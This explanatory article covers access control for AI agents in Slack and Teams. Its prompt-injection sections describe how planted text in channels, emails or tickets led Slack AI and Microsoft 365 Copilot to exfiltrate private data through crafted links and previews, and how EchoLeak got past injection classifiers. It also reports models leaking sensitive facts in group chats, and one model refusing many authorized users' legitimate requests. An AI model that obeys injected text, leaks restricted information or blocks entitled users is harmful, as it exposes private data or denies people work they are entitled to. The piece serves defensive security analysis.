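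Labels are a third option. When somebody shares a Word file in a Teams chat, Copilot can summarize it only for participants with access to the file. Microsoft says each summary carries the file's sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", which helps whoever handles the summary next. But an answer that combines ten files would need at least the strictest of their labels, and a Slack message like Ana's in #reorg may have no label at all. Slack recommends a similar but informal safeguard, which is for agents to name their sources, though in #launch even the words "based on #reorg" would reveal something.

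A private reply seems the best default because it keeps the full answer and doesn't require Ana to know what her colleagues can see, but somebody else may ask the same question the next day. When the group needs the answer, a preview is reasonable if it lists the sources and the readers who can't open them.

Anthropic avoids part of the problem by giving Claude Tag the channel's access instead of the asker's. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) suggests that administrators can set each channel's access to suit its "least-privileged member". This works if one member's access is contained in everyone else's. Neither Ben nor Cy is the less privileged, since each can read a private channel that the other can't. The administrator would have to limit the channel's access to what both can read, and reconsider it when somebody joins. Anthropic warns that anyone who joins a public channel can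 use whatever access an administrator has attached to it.

Claude Tag seems to enforce the boundary well, at least for private Slack channels. In *Inside Claude Tag*, the security company Pluto Security reports asking Claude to summarize a private channel from outside it. Claude refused both non-members and a member, but it read the messages normally when asked inside the channel.

### Leaving the judgment to the model

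Developers could also give the language model everything and rely on it to leave out what the readers shouldn't see. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how well models do this.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) built 562 artificial workplace group chats around 11 teams of 20 invented employees. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's private conversations. The notes mix sensitive facts, such as a health condition, with useful preferences, such as avoiding extra work. The chat ends with a question that the assistant can answer without revealing the sensitive part. Another language model judges whether the answer reveals the sensitive part, directly or by strong implication.

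To isolate the effect of the group, the researchers also told each model that only the person asking would see its reply. In both versions, they told it who shouldn't receive the sensitive information. Four of the seven models give a fair picture of the results:

| Model | Leaks with one reader | Leaks in a group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
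| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models leaked more in a group, all except Llama 3.1 8B. In the main test, which didn't explicitly warn the model about who should be left out, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of chats. The strictest privacy instructions cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. With instructions that took the model through the privacy question step by step, it leaked in 12.9% of chats and 71.9% of answers were useful.

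Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested why the models failed. Smaller models often lost track of who was in the conversation. In many of the strongest models' leaks, the model included the information in its answer even though, when asked separately, it could identify the people and judge correctly that the group shouldn't get it.

The absolute leak rates are probably too high for real offices. The benchmark counts every disclosure as a leak, though many people would willingly tell their team about a bad back, and another model wrote all the chats. The newest models may also leak less. The comparison between one reader and a group is more reliable because both versions used the same chats.

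Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested the related skill of telling apart people who ask the same agent for different things. In one scenario, the agent guards a resource such as a salary database, whose contents a human resources director is allowed to see but an engineer is not. Some users try tricks such as falsely claiming to be authorized. Each of 26 models got a privacy score for refusing unauthorized users and a utility score for helping authorized ones, both out of 100.

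GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it protected the data partly by refusing requests from people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for utility. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best balance, with 98.1 and 92.9. Several models got worse as the conversation went on, which a short test before deployment could easily miss. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

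These scores are better than MuPPET's, perhaps because the agent had an explicit list of who could see what. The test users were also trying to cheat, which most colleagues don't do. But an agent in a large company answers thousands of questions, so even a low leak rate would produce frequent leaks. Yang and colleagues conclude that leakage under such pressure makes authorization checks outside the model necessary.

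*Harness-MU* (2026) adds one such check at the end. Its software compares every outgoing reply with a list of restricted values and, if it finds one, replaces the text with an apology. It also instructs the model not to say who has access, since "only the HR director can see that" leaks a little information too. Because the check looks for matching text, it would catch an exact salary but probably not "a bit under twice what Ben earns", and nobody could list every phrase that hints at a reorganization.

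### Confused deputies

Ana exposed #reorg by accident. An attacker can cause the same kind of leak deliberately, using an agent that has access the attacker lacks.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file. A user who doesn't have access to that file names it as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user was allowed to run the compiler, but the mistake was using the compiler's permission to carry out the user's request.

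A workplace agent can be a confused deputy without any technical trick. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of a product manager who gets Claude to roll back a software release that they couldn't roll back themselves. The group recommends checking the requester's own permissions as well as the channel's. Anthropic says it plans to add such a check.

Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because an attacker the agent doesn't take requests from can still put text where the agent will read it, such as a public channel, a support ticket or an email. When Ana asks a question, the language model receives her words and the search results together as text, and it may follow any instructions in those results.

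### Slack AI in 2024 and Copilot in 2025

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor disclosed a flaw of this kind in Slack AI, Slack's own assistant features. According to its report, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, an attacker with an account in the workspace could post instructions in a public channel. When a colleague later asked about something in a private channel, Slack AI could retrieve the attacker's post along with the private text, follow the instructions, and produce a link with the private information hidden in its address. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker's server.

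The attacker never had access to the private channel. The colleague was allowed to read both the private channel and the public one, so Slack AI passed the permission check for both. Even the intersection rule would have allowed the answer, because Slack AI showed it only to the colleague, but the information still leaked through the link.

Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. SC Media's report focused on deceptive links, while PromptArmor stressed the theft of private data. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in its collection of AI incidents, also records the fix.

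The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered and named by Aim Labs, was more serious because the attacker could be a stranger. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single crafted email could make Copilot send company data to an outside server without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its filter for removing suspicious links.

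Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers didn't need to do anything and that there was no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

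Both flaws depend on the same three conditions. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Willison had by then seen similar attacks on a dozen products. Nearly every useful agent in Slack or Teams reads both private conversations and text that other people wrote, so the ability to send data out is often the easiest of the three to remove.

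### Link previews as a way out

Messaging apps make that harder because they open links automatically. When a message contains a web address, Slack fetches the page to build a preview. In February 2026, PromptArmor described how these previews can leak data without anyone clicking a link. If an injected instruction makes an agent post a link with stolen data in its address, the preview request sends that data to the linked site as soon as the agent replies.

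In an earlier case, from 2025, Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reported this weakness in a Slack MCP server written by Anthropic, which is separate from the one Slack now runs. Even if an agent could post only in one private channel with no attacker among its members, a link posted there could still carry data to the attacker's server. The channel's privacy limited who could read the message, but it didn't stop the link's preview request from going outside the workspace.

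The suggested repair was to switch off previews whenever the server posts a message:

```
unfurl_links: false,
unfurl_media: false
```

Any developer whose agent posts in Slack should consider doing the same. This is slightly less convenient for readers. It closes the automatic route, but a person could still click the link.

### Defenses in 2026

Models have become better at ignoring injected instructions. Pluto Security planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues, documents and a configuration file that Claude Tag loads automatically, and Claude refused to follow any of them. In one test, the researchers asked for a summary of a support ticket that contained a hidden instruction to set up a daily task. Claude summarized the ticket and pointed out that the instruction hadn't come from the user.

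That's a good result, but Pluto Security warns that its attempts weren't exhaustive and that a model's behavior can vary between runs. *Prompt injection*, in the documentation for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, cites published attack success rates above 80% against leading defenses once human attackers adapt to them. It advises treating the choice of model as a first layer of defense, backed by firm limits on tools, commands and channels.

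Limits on network access work even when the model is fooled. Claude Tag runs its work in an isolated environment that can reach only websites an administrator or the default settings allow. When Pluto Security had Claude contact a server outside that list, the network blocked the request and logged the user, channel and thread. Opening a web page to "summarize" it failed in the same way. The same block would apply to an injected instruction to send data to an unknown server, but it wouldn't stop Claude from posting the data in the wrong Slack channel.

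Anthropic also limits whose words count as instructions. Anyone in a thread can normally redirect Claude Tag by replying. But if Ana lets it use her own connected accounts for a task, it should treat other people's posts as information, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity*, and it holds some results for her to review before posting. This still depends on the model distinguishing instructions from information. A stronger measure applies to people whom an administrator has barred from using Claude. Anthropic says the software withholds their replies in other people's threads from Claude.

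Memory is harder to defend, because text can affect answers long after anyone posted it. Claude Tag shares what it learns in public channels across the workspace and keeps each private channel's memory separate, as Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains. When Pluto Security had one user save a harmless made-up fact in a public channel, Claude repeated it to another user in a different channel, and later included it in an answer to a question that hadn't mentioned it. A plausible lie would presumably spread the same way. A fact saved in a private channel didn't surface in a public one. Pluto Security adds that guests can also get at memory from public channels if the company lets them use Claude, even though they can't open most of those channels.

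To catch both the careless answer and the injected one, software would have to track where information came from. It could attach a list of permitted readers to everything the agent reads, and compare those lists with the destination's readers before each post or web request. This would keep text from #reorg out of #launch, whether Ana's question or an attacker's message prompted the post. An unfamiliar website's readers are unknown, so the software would block anything private from going there. Yang and colleagues mention CaMeL, an existing design that moves information-flow checks outside the model in this way.

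Such a system would protect secrets but wouldn't ensure that answers are true, since an attacker could still plant a false statement that everyone is allowed to read. It would also be restrictive, because a language model mixes everything it has read, and the software often couldn't determine whether a message from #reorg had influenced a particular sentence. To be safe, the software would have to block an agent that had opened #reorg from posting in #launch until the agent restarted with a clean session. Anything the agent saved to memory in the meantime would need its own list of readers.

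## Agent accounts and narrower forms of delegation

Software that tracked where an agent's information came from could keep the news from #reorg out of #launch. It wouldn't stop the agent from telling a customer the wrong launch date, because that message reveals nothing secret. Preventing harmful actions requires limits on what the agent may do, and scopes set those limits very coarsely.

### What `chat:write` leaves open

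Suppose Priya has connected her Slack account to an agent and tells it, "Let the project channel know the launch has moved to Thursday." The agent uses her user token, which has the `chat:write` scope:

| | What Priya asked for | What her token allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Announcing the new date | Any message |
| Place | The project channel | Every conversation Priya can post in |
| Amount | One message | As many as Slack's rate limits permit |
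| Time | The next few minutes | Until the token expires or somebody revokes it |
| Requester | Priya | Anyone whose request the agent's software accepts |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Priya's token proves that she connected the agent, perhaps months ago. If Ben asks the agent for something and its software wrongly uses Priya's token, Slack can't distinguish that request from one of hers.

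With a bot token, channel membership usually limits where the agent can act, but the other rows stay the same. Amounts matter more when an agent can spend money through an outside service, because a permission to create purchase orders may cover both a $50 order and a $50,000 one.

The original digest app had these choices fixed in its code, but an agent's model makes them again for every request.

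### An account for the agent

One option is to stop lending the agent a person's account and give it one of its own, which the company manages much as it manages an employee's. Microsoft offers this through Entra Agent ID, an extension of its Entra directory. An agent can have up to four records there:

| Record | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Agent identity blueprint | A template for one kind of agent, with its credentials and shared permissions |
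| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in a tenant, so that it can create agents there |
| Agent identity | The account of one agent, which is a special kind of service principal |
| Agent's user account | An optional second account, for services that accept only users |

Microsoft gives the example of a company that uses a "Sales Assistant Agent" in several sales teams. Each team's agent has its own agent identity, but these identities all come from one blueprint. An administrator can therefore disable the South American team's agent alone, or every sales assistant at once.

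An agent identity has no password or key. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for its agents, which can work in three ways:

1. The agent acts in its own right. The token's subject (the party whose access applies) is the agent identity. This suits scheduled jobs and monitoring.
2. The agent acts for a signed-in user through the on-behalf-of flow. The user is the subject, and the token names the agent identity as the actor.
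3. The agent acts as its own user account. The blueprint impersonates the agent identity, which in turn impersonates the user account. The resulting token contains `idtyp=user`, so Microsoft 365 services accept it as a user's.

With this arrangement, companies do not have to protect a separate secret for every agent. But anyone who stole a blueprint's credentials could presumably act as any agent made from it.

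Agent identities also can't show users a consent page. According to entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, trying to show one produces an error, and the agent must be given its delegated permissions in advance. Microsoft says its usual workflow for requesting an administrator's consent doesn't work correctly for these agents, so users have to contact an administrator directly.

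### Agents that join a Teams channel

With a user account, an agent can have a mailbox, a calendar and a place in the organization chart, and people can add it to Teams. In one of Microsoft's examples, a research agent in a project team's channel finds documents during meetings, replies in threads and drafts the weekly status report. This is roughly the digest app's job with a much wider scope.

The account is more restricted than an employee's. It can't have a password or passkey, and Microsoft bars it from privileged administrator roles. Its default permissions resemble a guest's, though it can look up more users and groups. Administrators can also set Teams policies that control, for example, whether agents can delete messages they have sent or start group chats.

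According to Microsoft's guidance for the preview, an agent added to a Teams channel can use all of the channel's existing and future posts, files and meeting transcripts, whereas an ordinary bot receives only messages that mention it by default. Copying the agent on an email gives it the whole thread, including attachments.

Microsoft describes delegated access as lasting only for the request, and an agent's own access as "persistent, accumulative". It also warns that anyone who can talk to an agent with its own access may get an answer based on everything the agent can read. If Ana and Cy add an agent to #reorg and somebody else adds it to #launch, Dee could learn about the merger from it, even if nobody uses Ana's token and all the channel memberships are correct.

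Microsoft advises treating agents as "public collaborators" because they may repeat content to people who couldn't open the original, whatever its sensitivity label. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent as a member of a private project team. For its own Sales Development Agent, Microsoft removes unrelated deals from the context before the model writes to a customer. Microsoft doesn't impose this filtering on other companies' agents, but administrators can block an agent that doesn't support the controls they require.

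### Sponsors, reviews and deletion

An employee's account normally ends when the employee leaves, but no comparable event ends an agent's account. Microsoft therefore requires each agent to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for why the agent exists and whether it should continue. Owners, who handle the technical settings, and managers, who oversee the agent in the organization chart, are optional. If someone creates an agent through an app and names no sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor.

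Sponsors can disable or delete an agent but can't change its credentials. Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether sponsors can re-enable a disabled agent. According to the later changes that entradiff records, they need an owner or administrator to do it. This division of permissions is sensible because a team lead who is worried about an agent can stop it without knowing how it works.

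According to Microsoft, if an agent's sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Every agent therefore formally has a responsible human, though the manager may not know the agent exists.

Companies can give agents access through access packages, which bundle group memberships, application permissions and directory roles. A package can have an expiry date. As the date approaches, the sponsor is notified and can request an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. A Slack bot token keeps working by default, even if everyone has forgotten about the agent that uses it.

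The expiry date applies only to access the agent received through the package. If Priya shares a folder with the agent directly, the agent keeps that access until somebody revokes it. The same is probably true of Teams channel membership when a colleague adds the agent by hand.

Support for regular reviews is still developing. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said organizations could require sponsors to review their agents periodically but had to manage the reviews manually. Microsoft has since documented preview policies for periodic reconfirmation and for inactive agents. The default inactivity policy notifies owners after 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. It wouldn't catch an agent that is active but not useful, such as one that posts a weekly digest nobody reads.

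Two other gaps make these accounts harder to supervise:

- Audit logs record an agent identity as a service principal and an agent's user account as a user. An investigator has to look up the account's ID to learn that it belonged to an agent. If somebody deletes the agent identity, its user account can no longer sign in but stays in the tenant, without appearing disabled, until an administrator removes it.
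- Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of sign-in rules, follows the token's subject. Rules aimed at agents don't apply when an agent acts for Priya, because she is the subject. Rules aimed at all users don't apply to agents' user accounts. A company needs both kinds.

Much of the system was still in preview in early December 2026:

| Feature | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available |
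| Agent 365, for managing agents across Microsoft 365 | Launched in May 2026 |
| Agents with their own user identities in Agent 365 | In the Frontier preview as of May 2026 |
| Policies for inactivity and periodic reconfirmation | Preview |
| Temporary privileged access for agents | Preview, announced in November 2026 |
| Entra identities for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and others | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |

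Any Entra customer can create agent identities, but Microsoft requires Agent 365 for the security features that go with them, such as Conditional Access.

### Slack's version of an agent account

Slack still builds agents on apps. Each agent has a bot user, plus user tokens for people who connect their accounts. The bot user already does part of what an Entra agent account does, because it doesn't belong to an employee and has its own channel memberships.

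Slack doesn't appear to have an equivalent of the sponsor or the expiring access package. Its closest rule covers a company's internal apps, which stop working when none of their listed collaborators has an account left. This shuts down orphaned agents, including useful ones, while Microsoft's rule keeps them running under a manager who may not be monitoring them.

Agents on some platforms, including Agentforce from Slack's owner Salesforce, can now get an Entra identity (Microsoft, 2026). That would help a company keep an inventory of its agents. Slack would presumably still check the Slack token, so the new identity wouldn't narrow what an agent could do in Slack.

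### Recording both the person and the agent

An agent account shows which software acted, but if the agent acts in its own right, the token doesn't show who requested the action. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025), the service receiving the request should be able to verify that it's dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent is acting for, and that the agent has permission for the specific action.

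By this standard, a Slack bot token identifies an app but not a user. A user token identifies both, but doesn't show whether a language model is making the decisions. Both tokens grant permissions by kind of action, so neither fully meets the last requirement.

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for agents, and think the solution needn't differ much from how a calendar app gets access today. Tobin South also led work on the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which favors on-behalf-of tokens over impersonation, where an agent uses a person's identity and the record shows only that person.

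Several people have since proposed technical details in Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts lapse after six months unless somebody revises them, so a draft is weak evidence that Slack or Microsoft will adopt the proposal.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft that expired in February 2026, addressed the consent step by adding a `requested_actor` parameter to the authorization request to identify the agent that would receive access. *OAuth Actor Profile* (IETF, 2026), a draft from March, covers the token. It keeps the user in the token's `sub` (subject) field and the agent in its `act` (actor) field as a request moves from one service to the next. Auth0 has already adopted parts of this draft.

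The later drafts mostly combine existing pieces. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of the user's consent, policy checks and chains of agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) is designed to work without new token fields. It is probably easier to adopt, since companies could use more of their existing software.

### A token for one task

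The following invented token would let an agent carry out Priya's request and little else. It combines the `sub` and `act` fields with `authorization_details`, an existing OAuth field whose contents each service can define:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "chat.example",
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "launch-agent" },
  "iat": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796134200,
  "jti": "7f3a-0192",
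  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "chat_message",
      "actions": ["post"],
      "channel": "C123ABC456",
      "max_messages": 1,
      "task": "announce-new-launch-date"
    }
  ]
}
```

Priya is the user and `launch-agent` is the agent. The token works only with the chat service named in `aud`, from 2:00 to 2:10 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026. The service can use `jti`, the token's serial number, to count how many messages the agent has sent with it. Here is how the token would compare with an ordinary one if the agent attempted each of these actions first:

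| What the agent tries to do | `chat:write` on Priya's token | The task token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post the new date in the project channel at 2:03 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post it there twice | Allowed | Second message refused |
| Send it to Priya's manager | Allowed | Refused, wrong place |
| Post it at 2:20 | Allowed | Refused, expired |
| Post the wrong date in the project channel at 2:03 | Allowed | Allowed |

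The last row shows a limit of the approach. The `task` field helps an investigator reconstruct why the agent had access, but the chat service can't use that label to determine whether a message fulfills the task.

Microsoft's tokens can already name both the user and the agent, and they include extra fields describing each. But neither Slack nor Microsoft documents a token with task limits like these. A developer who wanted them in Slack would have to build a gateway, a program between the model and Slack that holds Priya's ordinary token and forwards only the requests that fit the task. The model would never handle the token. Slack would still accept anything the gateway sent, so the customer would have to trust whoever ran it.

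### Chains of agents

Now suppose the launch agent asks a separate scheduling agent to move the launch meeting. The new token could record both agents by putting one actor inside the other:

```
"sub": "priya",
"act": {
  "sub": "scheduling-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "launch-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is making the current request, and the inner actor came before it. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard that defines `act`, a service may base its decision on the current actor but must treat earlier ones as information only. The nesting therefore helps with investigations, but it doesn't stop the launch agent from handing work to an agent it shouldn't trust.

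A separate rule has to keep permissions from growing along the way. If *P(x)* is what *x* may do for this task, each handover should satisfy:

```
P(Priya) ⊇ P(launch-agent) ⊇ P(scheduling-agent)
```

Engineers call this attenuation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that cryptography can enforce it, so a later agent can't expand the permissions it received. But a model may choose the initial permissions, and cryptography can't correct a bad choice. If the launch agent reads a malicious message before requesting permissions, it might request far more than the task needs and pass them all on. It would be safer to set the permissions based on Priya's request alone, before the agent reads anyone else's text.

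When a delegation chain crosses a company boundary, the Actor Profile draft has the receiving side issue its own token, which keeps the names of the user and the agent. Whoever presents a token must also prove that they hold a matching cryptographic key so, unlike a Slack token, a copied token would be useless without the key.

Revoking permission is harder when agents share helpers. If Priya and Ben have both authorized the scheduling agent, Priya's withdrawal shouldn't end its work for Ben. VERA, a system described in the survey, treats each authorization as a link in a graph. An administrator can cut one link, and the shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path remains. This avoids disrupting other people's work, but an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to find every path.

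### Asking a person before acting

Unlike the task token, a confirmation step gives Priya a chance to catch the wrong launch date. The agent shows her the message and its destination, and she clicks a button to send it. The software should then send exactly what she approved. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes its own system for checking an agent's authority, describes a similar safeguard in Google's protocol for payments by agents. The user's authorization is a signed document tied to the transaction's contents by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. A chat agent's software could store a hash of the approved message and send only a message that matches it.

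The problem with approving each action is the number of requests. Suppose an agent asks Priya to approve 40 actions a day and one in 1,000 is a mistake. On average, she would see one action she should refuse about every 25 working days. How quickly people stop reading the requests probably depends on the job, but Priya is unlikely to read the thousandth as carefully as the first.

The OpenID Foundation's paper relies on a method in which the sign-in service contacts the user separately, for instance on their phone, while the agent waits for an answer. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, objects that this method can't keep up with agents that work autonomously.

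Confirmations are best kept for actions that are consequential or hard to undo, such as emailing a customer or deleting a channel. Even an emoji reaction needs confirmation if another app acts on it. The developer can't always know which reactions trigger other apps, so an administrator may have to list the actions that need confirmation.

### Short permissions and checks at each call

Short-lived permissions require less attention. A ten-minute token is almost useless to someone who steals it the next day, and nobody has to remember to revoke it. Microsoft applies this to powerful roles through just-in-time access, which gives an account a role only while the account needs it. In November, Microsoft released a preview that extends just-in-time access to agents (Microsoft, 2026).

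A ten-minute token, however, expires too soon for an agent that spends an afternoon reconciling invoices. If the agent's software can renew the token automatically, the expiry still protects against a stolen token but no longer limits how long the agent has access. Requiring a person to approve each renewal would bring back the repeated confirmation requests.

A policy check at each call can enforce limits that depend on earlier actions. *Provable Authority* would check before each transaction that the agent's authority is still current, and then issue a single-use credential. It applies limits to both single transactions and totals. Suppose an agent may spend $100 in total and two copies each try to make an $80 purchase at the same time. If each copy checks the balance before the other has paid, both purchases go through. *Provable Authority* avoids this by reserving the money in the same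 step as the check, so the second purchase fails.

Bounded Agents, another system in the survey, keeps a history of each session and rejects any combination of actions that a policy prohibits. A company could use such a policy to stop an agent from posting in #launch after it has read #reorg.

These checks don't tire anyone, and they work even when the model follows an injected instruction. But somebody has to write the rules beforehand. A limit like "one message in this channel" is easy to write as a rule, but Priya, or another model with its own errors, has to judge whether a message would annoy the customer.

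### Accounts that collect access

The strongest objection to agent accounts is that they will accumulate access, as employees' accounts do. People who change teams keep access to their old folders because removing it takes effort and leaving it causes no immediate trouble. If colleagues add a helpful agent to two more channels a week, it will be in about 100 channels after a year. Each addition may be reasonable, but hardly anyone at the company will have access to all of those channels.

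Microsoft says this pattern "most closely resembles adding an employee" and lists an agent's lack of human judgment about sensitive content among the risks. An employee in 100 channels usually knows what not to repeat. An agent with the same access may not, and it can search all 100 channels in seconds for anyone who asks.

Expiring packages and sponsors help, but they also create work. Organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November 2026, six months after its launch. If a company renews access for 3,000 agents twice a year, its sponsors face 6,000 decisions annually, and many will approve the renewal because the agent still seems to work. One practitioner told Microsoft that organizations that don't already review people's access will struggle with agents.

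Finer permissions have a similar drawback. Administrators can understand a dozen scopes, but not thousands of task rules that software writes every day. They would have to review the templates behind those rules instead. One template might let an agent post a single message in the channel where somebody asked for it. Unusual requests that no template covered would fail or need approval, and users would press for looser templates.

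The drawbacks of giving an agent its own account are smallest when it does one continuing job for one team. The agent can then have a sponsor who reads its work and be a member of only that team's channel. For an agent that serves the whole company, delegated access is usually safer, because the agent doesn't accumulate access that everyone can use.
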